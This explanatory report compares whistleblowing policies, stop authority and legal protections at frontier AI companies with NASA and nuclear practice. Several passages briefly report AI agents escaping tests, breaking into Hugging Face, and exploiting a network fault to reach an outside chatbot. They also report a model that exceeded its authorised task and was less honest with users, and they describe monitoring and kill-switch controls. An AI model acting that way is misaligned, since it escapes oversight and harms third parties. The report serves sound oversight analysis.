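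The system is good at finding hazards that recur across many airlines. It isn't designed to settle disputes, since NASA does not rule on whether an airline's decision was right or require the airline to answer. A similar system for AI companies would therefore supplement an internal dissent channel. Several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests, and through a shared system each company could have learned what the others' testers had noticed. AIWI runs a much smaller service, Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

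### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its whistleblowing policy. In that version, OpenAI (2024) referred objections to business or policy decisions, including launches, to the teams responsible for the subject. An employee's complaint that a launch was unsafe could therefore go to the people who had planned the launch.

OpenAI's (2026) revised policy, dated 12 January, grew from three pages to 13 and added a separate category for "AI Safety Concerns", which the Compliance team now reviews. In 2024 OpenAI explicitly forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. The new confidentiality section omits that ban and instead states that OpenAI cannot use the reporting tool's metadata to identify reporters.

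Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a whistleblowing policy that covered only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes that first version. In March 2026 Anthropic (2026) posted an update that added reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach. The update had been in use internally since February.

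| Clause | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025, with the March 2026 changes) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Misconduct, and any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy; informal questions about possible breaches added in 2026 |
| Who may report | Employees, interns, agents and other workers; outsourced workers take some misconduct reports to their own employer first | Employees and board members, and apparently research partners |
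| Recipient | Safety: normal discussion, with Compliance or the anonymous Integrity Line available at any time. Misconduct: also managers, HR, Legal and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about that officer; more channels added in 2026 |
| Anonymity | Two-way anonymous messages through the Integrity Line | Anonymous reports through a tool made by NAVEX |
| Deadline | Misconduct: aim to acknowledge in 2 business days, update within 30 days. Safety: none | None mentioned in AIWI's summary |
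| Examiner | Safety: Compliance with subject experts. Misconduct: an investigation team | The Responsible Scaling Officer or president receives the report; AIWI names no separate examiner |
| Reply | Safety: notice that the review has ended. Misconduct: the outcome, as far as privacy and law allow | None mentioned in AIWI's summary |
| Appeal | None | None mentioned in AIWI's summary |
| Checks on the channel | None stated | Continuing monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

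OpenAI's policy covers far more subjects, but uses its stronger procedure for misconduct. If an employee reports a colleague for fraud, an investigator gathers documents, interviews people and decides whether somebody broke a rule. If the employee reports that a model is unsafe, Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. By contrast, the NRC sends its own staff's reports of wrongdoing elsewhere and reserves its panel and appeal for professional disagreements.

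Safety questions depend heavily on context, and an investigator trained to find fraud may be a poor judge of a disputed test result. That gives OpenAI a reasonable argument for the lighter review, but the NRC deals with the same difficulty by appointing technically qualified people to the panel.

One weakness of Anthropic's policy is its narrow scope. In February 2026 the company replaced its framework with version 3.0, which the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. Staff can no longer use this channel to report conduct that the new version permits, however dangerous they think it is. The framework had reached version 3.4 by July, according to the cover of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), so an employee may have to work out which version applied on the day of a decision. The informal enquiries should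 help with that.

The president is also an awkward choice of alternative recipient, because Daniela Amodei, who holds the post, is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee with a concern about him would reasonably want a recipient who is not related to him. The additional channels may now provide one. Anthropic also has an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's update log, the trust has been able to request external review of the company's risk reports, so it would be a natural place to appeal about one.

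### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three companies had published a full whistleblowing policy by AIWI's January 2026 assessment. Outsiders get most of their information from codes of conduct and companies' survey answers, which they cannot check against the policies themselves.

Google publishes a code of conduct that lists ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation. In late 2025 Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledged reports within 7 days, gave updates within 30 and reached a final outcome within 90. People who filed reports could escalate them inside and outside the company if it missed a deadline. These written terms were stricter than OpenAI's current policy. Google DeepMind also said its whistleblowing function had its own AI experts. However, a Dutch evaluation of more than 70 companies, cited by AIWI, ranked Google's whistleblowing system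 among the bottom three.

Meta's code of conduct mentions a separate whistleblower policy that the Future of Life Institute could not find a public copy of, though the company does link to an anonymous reporting line. By July 2026 the institute thought Meta's policy was of reasonable quality but that the company's suppression of dissent undermined it.

xAI gave the weakest answers in the 2025 survey. Its policy explicitly covered only violations of law, set no deadlines and allowed anonymous reports without technical measures to protect the reporter, according to the Future of Life Institute. Stelling and colleagues had given xAI's safety framework a high score for speak-up culture that year, but the framework is a separate document, and an employee deciding whether to report would also need to know about the survey answers.

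### What the outside ratings measure

AIWI judged that OpenAI's revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It called the policy the most comprehensive any frontier developer had published. It also listed what was missing, including an appeal process, proof that Compliance is independent of executives, and any reporting on how well the channel works. California law requires some of the missing items, such as monthly updates to the person who raised the concern and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things without having written them into the policy.

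In its preliminary assessment, AIWI counted the new deadlines among the main improvements without noting that they apply to misconduct and not to safety concerns. The improvement is therefore smaller than the assessment suggests for the people AIWI mostly hopes to help. AIWI promised a fuller assessment.

Publishing the policy lets employees read it without asking for it. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one insider said that asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AIWI does not give the number of people surveyed, so these remarks cannot show how common such fears are. AIWI also argued that companies which do not publish their policies are unlikely to have stronger ones, but this is a weaker argument for publication because Google DeepMind's survey answers are some evidence against it.

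AIWI has two main levels of transparency. A company reaches the first by publishing its whistleblowing policy and the second by also publishing results, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and whether reporters stayed at the company. No frontier developer had reached the second level when AIWI last rated them, although 54 per cent of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published whistleblowing statistics. Anthropic had shared some figures informally, and would have more to publish if it monitored its channel as promised. Not every company has welcomed AIWI's campaign. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that an AI company he did not name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter.

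The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. In the July 2026 edition, the panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. These grades reflect each company's legal structure as well as whistleblowing. Five of the nine companies scored zero on every provision specific to AI safety in the policy assessment.

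As evidence of a good reporting culture, the Future of Life Institute wants an anonymous survey in which at least 70 per cent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in two years. This is harder to achieve than writing a good policy. However, the institute's own evidence on culture comes mainly from press reports and court cases, which miss employees who said nothing. It also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the report that OpenAI employees had warned about monitoring.

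### One concern, two procedures

Suppose an engineer at an AI company discovers that nobody is monitoring the environment for a test of how well agents can hack. The test starts on Monday and runs for three weeks. She tells the head of testing, who replies that monitoring would delay the release.

If the company had copied the NRC's process, she would fill in a form describing the company's position, her objection and the possible harm. The process requires an established position to disagree with, so the programme manager might send the form back if nobody ever decided to leave the environment unmonitored. The reply from the head of testing would help her show that the company had a position, provided she has it in writing.

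Next, the executive responsible for testing appoints the panel. He may take a week to find three qualified people who had no part in the test. One comes from her list, which makes it harder for him to choose only allies. The panel confirms with her what the dispute is about, reads the records and reports that the agents could reach the internet without being detected. The executive must then accept the finding or explain in writing why he rejects it. She can appeal to his superior.

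She would probably get a serious answer, but too late. Even if the panel met the 120-day goal, its answer would come more than three months after the test ended. At OpenAI, about two weeks passed between the monitoring alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face. An AI company that adopts the NRC's process needs a fast version for work already under way, in which the panel gives a provisional view within a day or two.

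Under OpenAI's policy, she could go to Compliance on the day she finds the problem, either by name or anonymously through the Integrity Line. If the testing team is small and she has already complained to its head, she will not stay anonymous for long. Compliance would probably class the report as an AI Safety Concern, since weak monitoring is among the policy's examples, and the report would then have no deadline. She could argue that the lack of monitoring is an intentional breach of company policy and therefore misconduct, but she would have to show that a rule required monitoring and that somebody knowingly ignored it.

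Compliance next consults subject experts. These could include the people running the test, since they know the environment best and the policy doesn't exclude them. The review could end without anyone examining whether the agents can escape, because Compliance only has to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information. If the head of testing and the responsible executives know that monitoring is missing and have chosen to proceed, Compliance can conclude that this is a business decision made with appropriate involvement. The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives knew of the two employees' worries about monitoring and put the release schedule first, so a review of this kind might have found nothing wrong.

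Compliance can instead refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group that advises them, or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the engineer cannot require it to do so. If Compliance closes the case, it tells her that the review is over. The policy gives her no internal appeal, though she may still contact a public authority.

OpenAI could fix most of this without copying the NRC's whole process. It could require the head of testing to answer her evidence in writing before Monday, have someone from outside the testing team check the answer, and let her take the answer directly to the board committee if it is inadequate.

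## How to weigh a warning and who may stop work

Someone with the power to stop the work has to decide whether an objection justifies stopping it. Most warnings are about harm that never happens, and a company that paused for every one would release very little. The decision-maker has to weigh the chance of harm against the drawbacks of waiting, often with poor evidence for both.

### Warnings that came to nothing

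Accident investigators work backwards from an accident, so they find the engineer whose warning was right. Similar memos may exist in the files of safe projects, but nobody searches those files with the same care. Readers of accident reports therefore cannot tell how often a given kind of warning proves correct, because that requires a count of all warnings, including those that no accident followed. NASA's managers similarly left out shuttle flights with undamaged O-rings when they compared temperatures.

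Managers can face a very large number of warnings. According to the accident board, when Columbia was lost NASA had waivers in force for more than 3,000 parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. Each waiver recorded a known danger, but nearly all of those parts worked on every flight. A manager looking for the most serious warning would have had to consider thousands.

Knowing how events turned out also changes how people judge the earlier evidence. Psychologists call this *hindsight bias*, and Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975. He gave people a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won put it at about 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other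 groups that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, and each group rated the outcome it had heard about as more likely. In a further experiment, he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, but this hardly reduced the bias.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students in Israel how likely various events on the trips were. For events they believed had happened, most students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. So an engineer who remembers being sure of a danger may be sincerely mistaken, and so may a manager who remembers that nobody seemed worried.

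In later experiments the average effect was fairly small, but it can be large enough to change a verdict. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people whether a city should pay for a bridge operator through the winter as a precaution against flooding. Only 24 per cent of those who decided in advance thought it should, while 57 per cent of those who knew that a flood had followed thought the city had been negligent.

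The evidence about Challenger's O-rings also looked more mixed before the launch than afterwards. But hindsight bias does not excuse every ignored warning. Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch before anyone knew the outcome, and OceanGate dismissed David Lochridge instead of scanning its submersible's hull. An assessor can reduce the bias by giving an outside specialist the documents written before the decision, mixed with documents from projects that ended safely, and withholding the outcomes.

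### A rule for deciding when to pause

A simple rule is to pause when *p* × *L* > *C*, where *p* is the probability of harm, *L* is the loss that a pause would avert, and *C* is the cost of the pause. The American judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been negligent. The threshold probability, above which a pause is justified, is *C* / *L*.

Suppose a company receives 100 objections over several years. All the numbers in this example are invented. A pause costs $4 million and always reveals the hazard if there is one, and an accident costs $100 million. The threshold is therefore 4 per cent. The objections differ in strength:

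- 50 are weak, each with a 2 per cent chance of being right, so on average one of them concerns a real hazard.
- 40 are moderate, at 5 per cent each, so two concern real hazards.
- 10 are strong, at 30 per cent each, so three concern real hazards.

The table gives the total cost of pauses and accidents under four policies, for accidents of three sizes.

| The company pauses for | False alarms | Hazards missed | Total if an accident costs $10 million | Total if it costs $100 million | Total if it costs $1 billion |
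|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No objections | 0 | 6 | **$60 million** | $600 million | $6 billion |
| The 10 strong ones | 7 | 3 | $70 million | $340 million | $3.04 billion |
| The 50 strong and moderate ones | 45 | 1 | $210 million | **$300 million** | $1.2 billion |
| All 100 | 94 | 0 | $400 million | $400 million | **$400 million** |

When an accident costs $100 million, the company does best to pause for the strong and moderate objections. Its 50 pauses cost $200 million and prevent five accidents that would have cost $500 million. Because the other 45 pauses turn up nothing, an executive might wrongly conclude that the engineers raise too many false alarms.

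One of the 50 weak objections was right, so the company also misses one hazard. After the accident, investigators will find that objection in the files, and it will look stronger than it did when it arrived. Going ahead was still reasonable, because nobody could tell the correct objection from the other 49.

The number of objections that justify a pause depends on how much an accident would cost. At $1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.4 per cent and all 100 objections justify a pause. At $10 million, the threshold rises to 40 per cent and none do.

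Managers who require proof of danger raise the threshold for pausing, often without noticing. If they will pause only when an objector shows that harm is more likely than not, none of the 100 objections qualifies, so the company never pauses and loses $600 million, twice as much as necessary. A threshold of 50 per cent would make sense only if a pause cost half as much as an accident. Thiokol's engineers faced an even higher threshold when they had to prove that Challenger was not ready to fly.

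A company can also make the check cheaper. If repeating one test over two days costs $200,000 and would settle the matter, the threshold is 0.2 per cent and even the weak objections justify running it. But a pause that finds the hazard only half the time averts half the loss, which doubles the threshold to 8 per cent, and the moderate objections would no longer justify stopping. Someone who asks for a pause should therefore say what the company will do with the time.

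### What the rule leaves out

Often nobody knows the probability of harm. Roger Boisjoly, for example, could not quantify his concern about the O-rings. But a rough range can be enough to decide whether to pause. If everyone agrees that the chance of harm is between 5 and 40 per cent, the company in the example should pause without waiting for agreement on an exact figure. If the range is 1 to 10 per cent, the rule does not settle whether to pause, and the company should look for a quick check that would narrow the range.

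The rule also treats losses as if they average out. A company can absorb one accident that costs $100 million, but nobody can make up for an accident that kills thousands of people. Work can resume after a pause, so the threshold for stopping it should be lower when the possible harm is permanent. But anyone can imagine a catastrophe large enough to justify stopping any project, so objectors still need some evidence that links the work to the harm.

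A company's threshold for pausing also depends on how much of the loss it would bear. Suppose the company in the example would bear only $20 million of the $100 million loss and the public would bear the rest. A purely self-interested company would set its threshold at 20 per cent and pause only for the ten strong objections. An executive whose bonus depends on the launch date might set it even higher. Someone who gains from going ahead should therefore not be the only person to estimate the probability.

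AI companies add that a pause may help a less careful rival. That could harm the public as well as the company, but the company has an interest in overstating the harm. An assessor can ask which rival the company means, how much a two-week pause would help that rival, and whether the company has asked the rival to pause too.

### Who should have stop authority

Some employers let any worker stop a job. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line stops if they cannot fix the problem in time. Since 2013, US rules have required offshore oil operators to give everyone on a rig the authority to stop work that poses an imminent danger. This authority lets the people closest to a hazard act quickly, but it fails when they misread the evidence. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig had authority to stop work in April 2010, but the crew misinterpreted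 a pressure test and carried on, and the blowout killed 11 workers.

At an AI company, the power of any employee to stop work suits a single test or training job, which staff can restart the next day. It suits a major release less well, because any one of several thousand employees could delay the release indefinitely. A company could let an individual's stop expire after 24 hours unless a second person or body extends it. The individual would then also not have to defend the longer delay alone.

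NASA adopted a different arrangement after losing Columbia. The accident board had recommended an independent authority, with its own funding, that would be responsible for the technical requirements and approve every waiver. NASA first tried relying on individually appointed engineers, then early in 2006 settled on a *technical authority* with separate branches for engineering, safety and crew health. Its members do not answer to the manager whose project they review. A manager who wants to depart from a requirement needs their agreement, and unresolved disputes go up the hierarchy, as far as the NASA administrator if necessary.

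NASA's arrangement guarantees that a technical authority outside the project will argue the case, but the administrator can still overrule that authority, as Michael Griffin did over Discovery's launch in 2006.

A safety committee can combine several kinds of expertise and compare risks across projects. But if it can only make recommendations, executives who want to go ahead can ignore them. Members who also run projects the committee reviews may hesitate to stop the work of a colleague whose support they will need later.

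A board can overrule the chief executive, which none of the others can do. But directors meet only a few times a year and get most of their information about the company from the executives they supervise. A board can therefore more easily delay a release with a known date than stop a test that suddenly goes wrong. A company needs at least two kinds of authority to stop work, one for emergencies and one for overruling decisions that executives have already made.

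### The shuttle flight that waited

In November 2008, during the launch of the shuttle Endeavour, flight controllers noticed an unexpected increase in hydrogen flow from one engine. *Getting to “Yes”* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013) recounts that engineers later found a fragment had broken off a tapered plug in a valve that regulated the flow. A loose fragment might puncture a hydrogen line. The next flight, Discovery's mission STS-119, would use the same kind of valve. There were only twelve flight-certified valves, and NASA had closed the facility that tested them. Managers wanted to launch before mid-March to avoid a clash with a Russian flight to the International Space Station.

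At the first readiness review, on 3 February 2009, engineers said they did not understand the hydrogen flow well enough to estimate how likely another plug was to break. More tests followed. The day before the second review, some managers still wanted to redesign the valves, while others thought exhaustive testing had shown that Discovery could fly safely, according to Harwood's *NASA officials poised for shuttle launch date debate* (2009). The shuttle programme recommended accepting the risk, according to NASASpaceflight's *STS-119* (2009), and several participants came to the meeting intending to record their dissent.

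The second review, on 20 February, lasted nearly 14 hours and involved more than 100 people. An engineer, Gene Grush, learned by telephone that one test centre had used fragments softer than the real ones, and he told the room that its good results were no longer conservative. Towards the end, the chairman, William Gerstenmaier, described what a delay would do to the shuttle and station schedules. A few people took this as pressure to approve the flight, and others as useful context. He then gave each group 40 minutes to confer and asked for its decision. The engineering and safety organisations said they were not ready to fly. Senior managers set no launch date (Harwood, 2009, *Shuttle launch put on hold*). Gerstenmaier told SpaceNews, "We need to complete more work."

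Thiokol's managers had decided in 1986 without polling their engineers. In 2009 the chairman asked the engineers directly, and everyone treated the missing data as a reason to wait.

In that time, the engineers found that an electrical probe could detect cracks in a plug without the polishing that would have voided its certification. They also learned that small cracks grew slowly enough for a plug that passed the inspection to last at least one flight. A third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March.

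The case shows that people could stop a launch the programme wanted, but not that the delay prevented an accident, since Discovery might have flown just as safely in February. Kohut and Cohen wrote for NASA's own magazine and mostly quoted people who were pleased with the outcome, but news reports from February 2009 confirm that managers were divided and that the launch had to wait. The shuttle lifted off only about two weeks after its previous target date and before the Russian flight, so nobody found out whether the objections would have prevailed if they had meant a delay of several months.

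### Who can halt work at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) divides the decision among three groups. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs, executives accept or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions. According to OpenAI (2025), the committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved its safety concerns. That power alone would not have stopped the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the company was not releasing anything.

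OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs quickly, which it announced in November 2026. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Every research job that involves AI agents must have an approved *safety case*, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to do. If the monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all the jobs that depend on it stop.

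Deciding to stop a job can take much longer than detecting a problem. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Faster switches help only after a person or program has decided to use them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August OpenAI had told its safety, security and research teams that it expected them to pause activity after a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Such an expectation makes it easier for on-call staff to stop a test without first asking an executive.

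Under the safety framework that Anthropic replaced in February 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. If they chose to go ahead, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust first. The trust can choose a majority of the directors, which gives it influence over the company's leaders but no quick way to stop a particular test. The current framework may divide these duties differently, so an assessor should ask who could immediately stop a training run if the chief executive wanted it to continue.

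### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August. It had stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyberattack skill in the company's framework.

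The second pause followed the incident of 20 September. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though The Free Press Journal could not identify which ones (*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use only about seven weeks later, on 17 November (Exame, 2026).

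Anthropic delayed the early training of new models by six weeks. It told reporters that the decision was independent of any security incident.

Test results and monitoring are the most likely immediate cause of OpenAI's decisions. The September pause began on the day a monitoring system caught the agent, and Jain cited specific shortcomings in GPT-6.1 Astra. But in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, staff had let a test continue after an alert. By September, OpenAI knew how much damage its agents could do, so it had reason to raise its estimates of the probability and the loss.

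The role of staff objections is harder to establish. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, reported that researchers had raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. They may have objected against their managers' wishes, or reported poor results to managers who agreed with them. Only the first case would be evidence that dissent can stop a release at OpenAI. The company could settle this by publishing who proposed the delay, who opposed it and when.

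Outside pressure was strong as well. In the two weeks before the September pause, Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic and Dario Amodei called for slower development. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the day after OpenAI confirmed the Astra decision. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, but that was too late to affect the pauses, which were already over. The earlier pressure may have made pausing easier, since a company falls less far behind when its rivals are also under pressure to slow down. That would have made OpenAI more willing to act on a bad test result, even if nobody outside the company asked it to stop a particular model.

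In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error for rewards. Missing evidence would then delay the work, as it did for Discovery in 2009. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Their benefit will depend on whether reviewers can reject them.

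Safety work remains expensive. The monitoring that OpenAI added after the Hugging Face attack uses about 20 per cent more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common industry standards. Every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building models above an agreed level of capability. Such standards would make pausing less of a disadvantage and so lower the threshold for stopping work. But OpenAI left open how the limits would be enforced, and outsiders cannot verify the figures it published for its preferred measure of capability.

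## How to protect people who speak and set rules for outside contact

An employee who persuades a company to delay a release has cost it money and may have embarrassed a manager. If colleagues then see that person lose a job, shares or interesting work, they will probably keep quiet about their own doubts. Employees are hardest to protect when their objections involve company secrets. A company has good reasons to control what staff tell outsiders, but it can use the same controls to hide a danger.

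### What protection has to cover

Dismissal is the most visible penalty, but its motive is hard to prove because the employer almost always gives another reason and holds most of the records. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. Outsiders and most of her former colleagues cannot tell who is right.

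Losing equity can hurt more than losing a salary. Staff at AI companies earn much of their pay in shares that vest over several years, so being dismissed shortly before shares vest can cost them a lot of money. Even vested shares may be hard to sell, because shareholders in a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. A company that can exclude former employees from these sales can punish someone years after they leave.

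Subtler penalties include poor reviews, dull assignments and, for AI researchers, less computing power for experiments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, bans retaliation "in any form" against people who report severe risks to the authorities. Its examples include demotion, legal action, negative evaluations and hostile work environments, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for AI company staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026).

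Contracts can silence people before anyone has to punish them. A company needs *confidentiality agreements*, which bar people from revealing secrets, to protect its designs and its customers' data. *Non-disparagement agreements* mostly protect its reputation, because they bar criticism even when it is true and reveals nothing secret.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements under threat of losing their vested shares. The agreements also barred them from mentioning that the agreements existed, so people who signed could not warn colleagues who would later face the same terms. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, so he was free to warn them.

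The news site Vox published the story on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do so, including incorporation papers Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature does not prove that he had read the clause, but it shows that the threat extended beyond paperwork handled by junior lawyers.

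On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed its exit papers. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them, and removed the clause from its standard exit papers. In June it said that former staff could sell shares on the same terms as current staff. Former staff still had to keep company secrets.

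In July 2024, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's other agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures. Sayidali and colleagues point out that OpenAI backed down over the exit agreements because of press coverage, while the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection.

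### The law in California and the European Union

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations. Its strongest protection, in section 1107.1 of the state's Labor Code, is for *covered employees*, whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees, or use a contract or policy to stop them, for reporting a breach of the frontier AI law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the information, not proof.

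A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A model might do this, for example, by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

Covered employees can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their superiors or another covered employee with the power to investigate. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also give them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The company therefore has to be able to reply to someone it cannot identify, which an ordinary suggestion box does not allow.

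If a dispute reaches court, the employee has to show that the report contributed to the penalty. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This rule helps employees, who seldom have access to the manager's emails. It would probably not have helped the executive OpenAI fired in January, because child safety falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

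Other employees in California rely on section 1102.5, which protects people who report violations of law. SB 53 expanded what they can report, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and exposes them to fines of up to $1 million for each failure to follow it. Kodama and Chen explain that any California employee who tells a government agency or a responsible manager about such a failure is therefore reporting a violation of law. As with a company's own reporting channel, this protection covers less if the company loosens its framework.

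In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 to breaches of the Act, and this protection is enforceable from August 2026. The directive covers contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It voids contracts that waive their rights. Once someone shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. People can report internally or to an authority. They can also go public if nobody acts in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public.

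The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, so an employee could report a failure to do so as a breach of law. However, the directive protects only people whose contracts fall under EU law, as Kodama and Chen note, and the companies that train most frontier models are headquartered in the United States.

### The federal bill

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors throughout the United States. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect reports of security flaws that could let outsiders steal AI technology, breaches of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, even if the danger broke no law. As introduced, the bill would also void agreements that waive these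 rights.

Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and somebody would have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so Grassley will lose the chair of the Judiciary Committee.

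### The record of the nuclear whistleblower law

Congress has protected nuclear workers since 1978. The current law forbids employers from punishing workers who report an alleged violation, refuse to take part in one or talk to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Workers who are punished can complain to the Department of Labor, and the NRC can separately fine the company.

A procedural rule can defeat a good complaint. In 1984 Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, complained to the company and the NRC about radioactive spills that colleagues had not cleaned up. When nothing changed, she deliberately left a contaminated table uncleaned and marked the spots with red tape. The company charged her with knowingly failing to clean up contamination, and she lost her job. A Labor Department judge found that General Electric had broken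 the law, but the department dismissed her case because she had filed it after the 30-day deadline. In 1990 the Supreme Court allowed her to sue under state law instead, and in 1992 Congress extended the deadline to 180 days.

The NRC's powers mattered more at Millstone, a power station in Connecticut. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer there, objected that the plant was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. He pursued the matter for years, and *Time* put him on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three reactors had shut down. An NRC review concluded that for years Millstone had not tolerated dissent. The agency ordered the owner to hire an independent team to oversee how it treated employees' concerns, and made progress on this a condition of restarting. Two reactors restarted, in 1998 and 1999.

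The nuclear record is mixed, since English lost her job and Galatis needed coverage in a national magazine. But the owner had a financial reason to treat objectors better, because an agency could keep its reactors shut. No US agency has comparable power over an AI company. Nuclear workers also benefit from detailed licences, which let them present most safety concerns as alleged violations.

### Concerns the laws leave out

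California now protects some reports of dangers that involve no lawbreaking, but only if the danger is catastrophic and the person reporting it works on risk. An engineer on a product team who thinks a lawful release will harm thousands of users in small ways has little protection there.

Staff who raise doubts are harder to protect than staff who report dangers. An engineer whose safety test gives different results on different days has evidence only that nobody knows whether there is a "specific and substantial danger". If the company publishes the test as a clean pass, she may be able to report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. Until then, she depends on the company's own rules.

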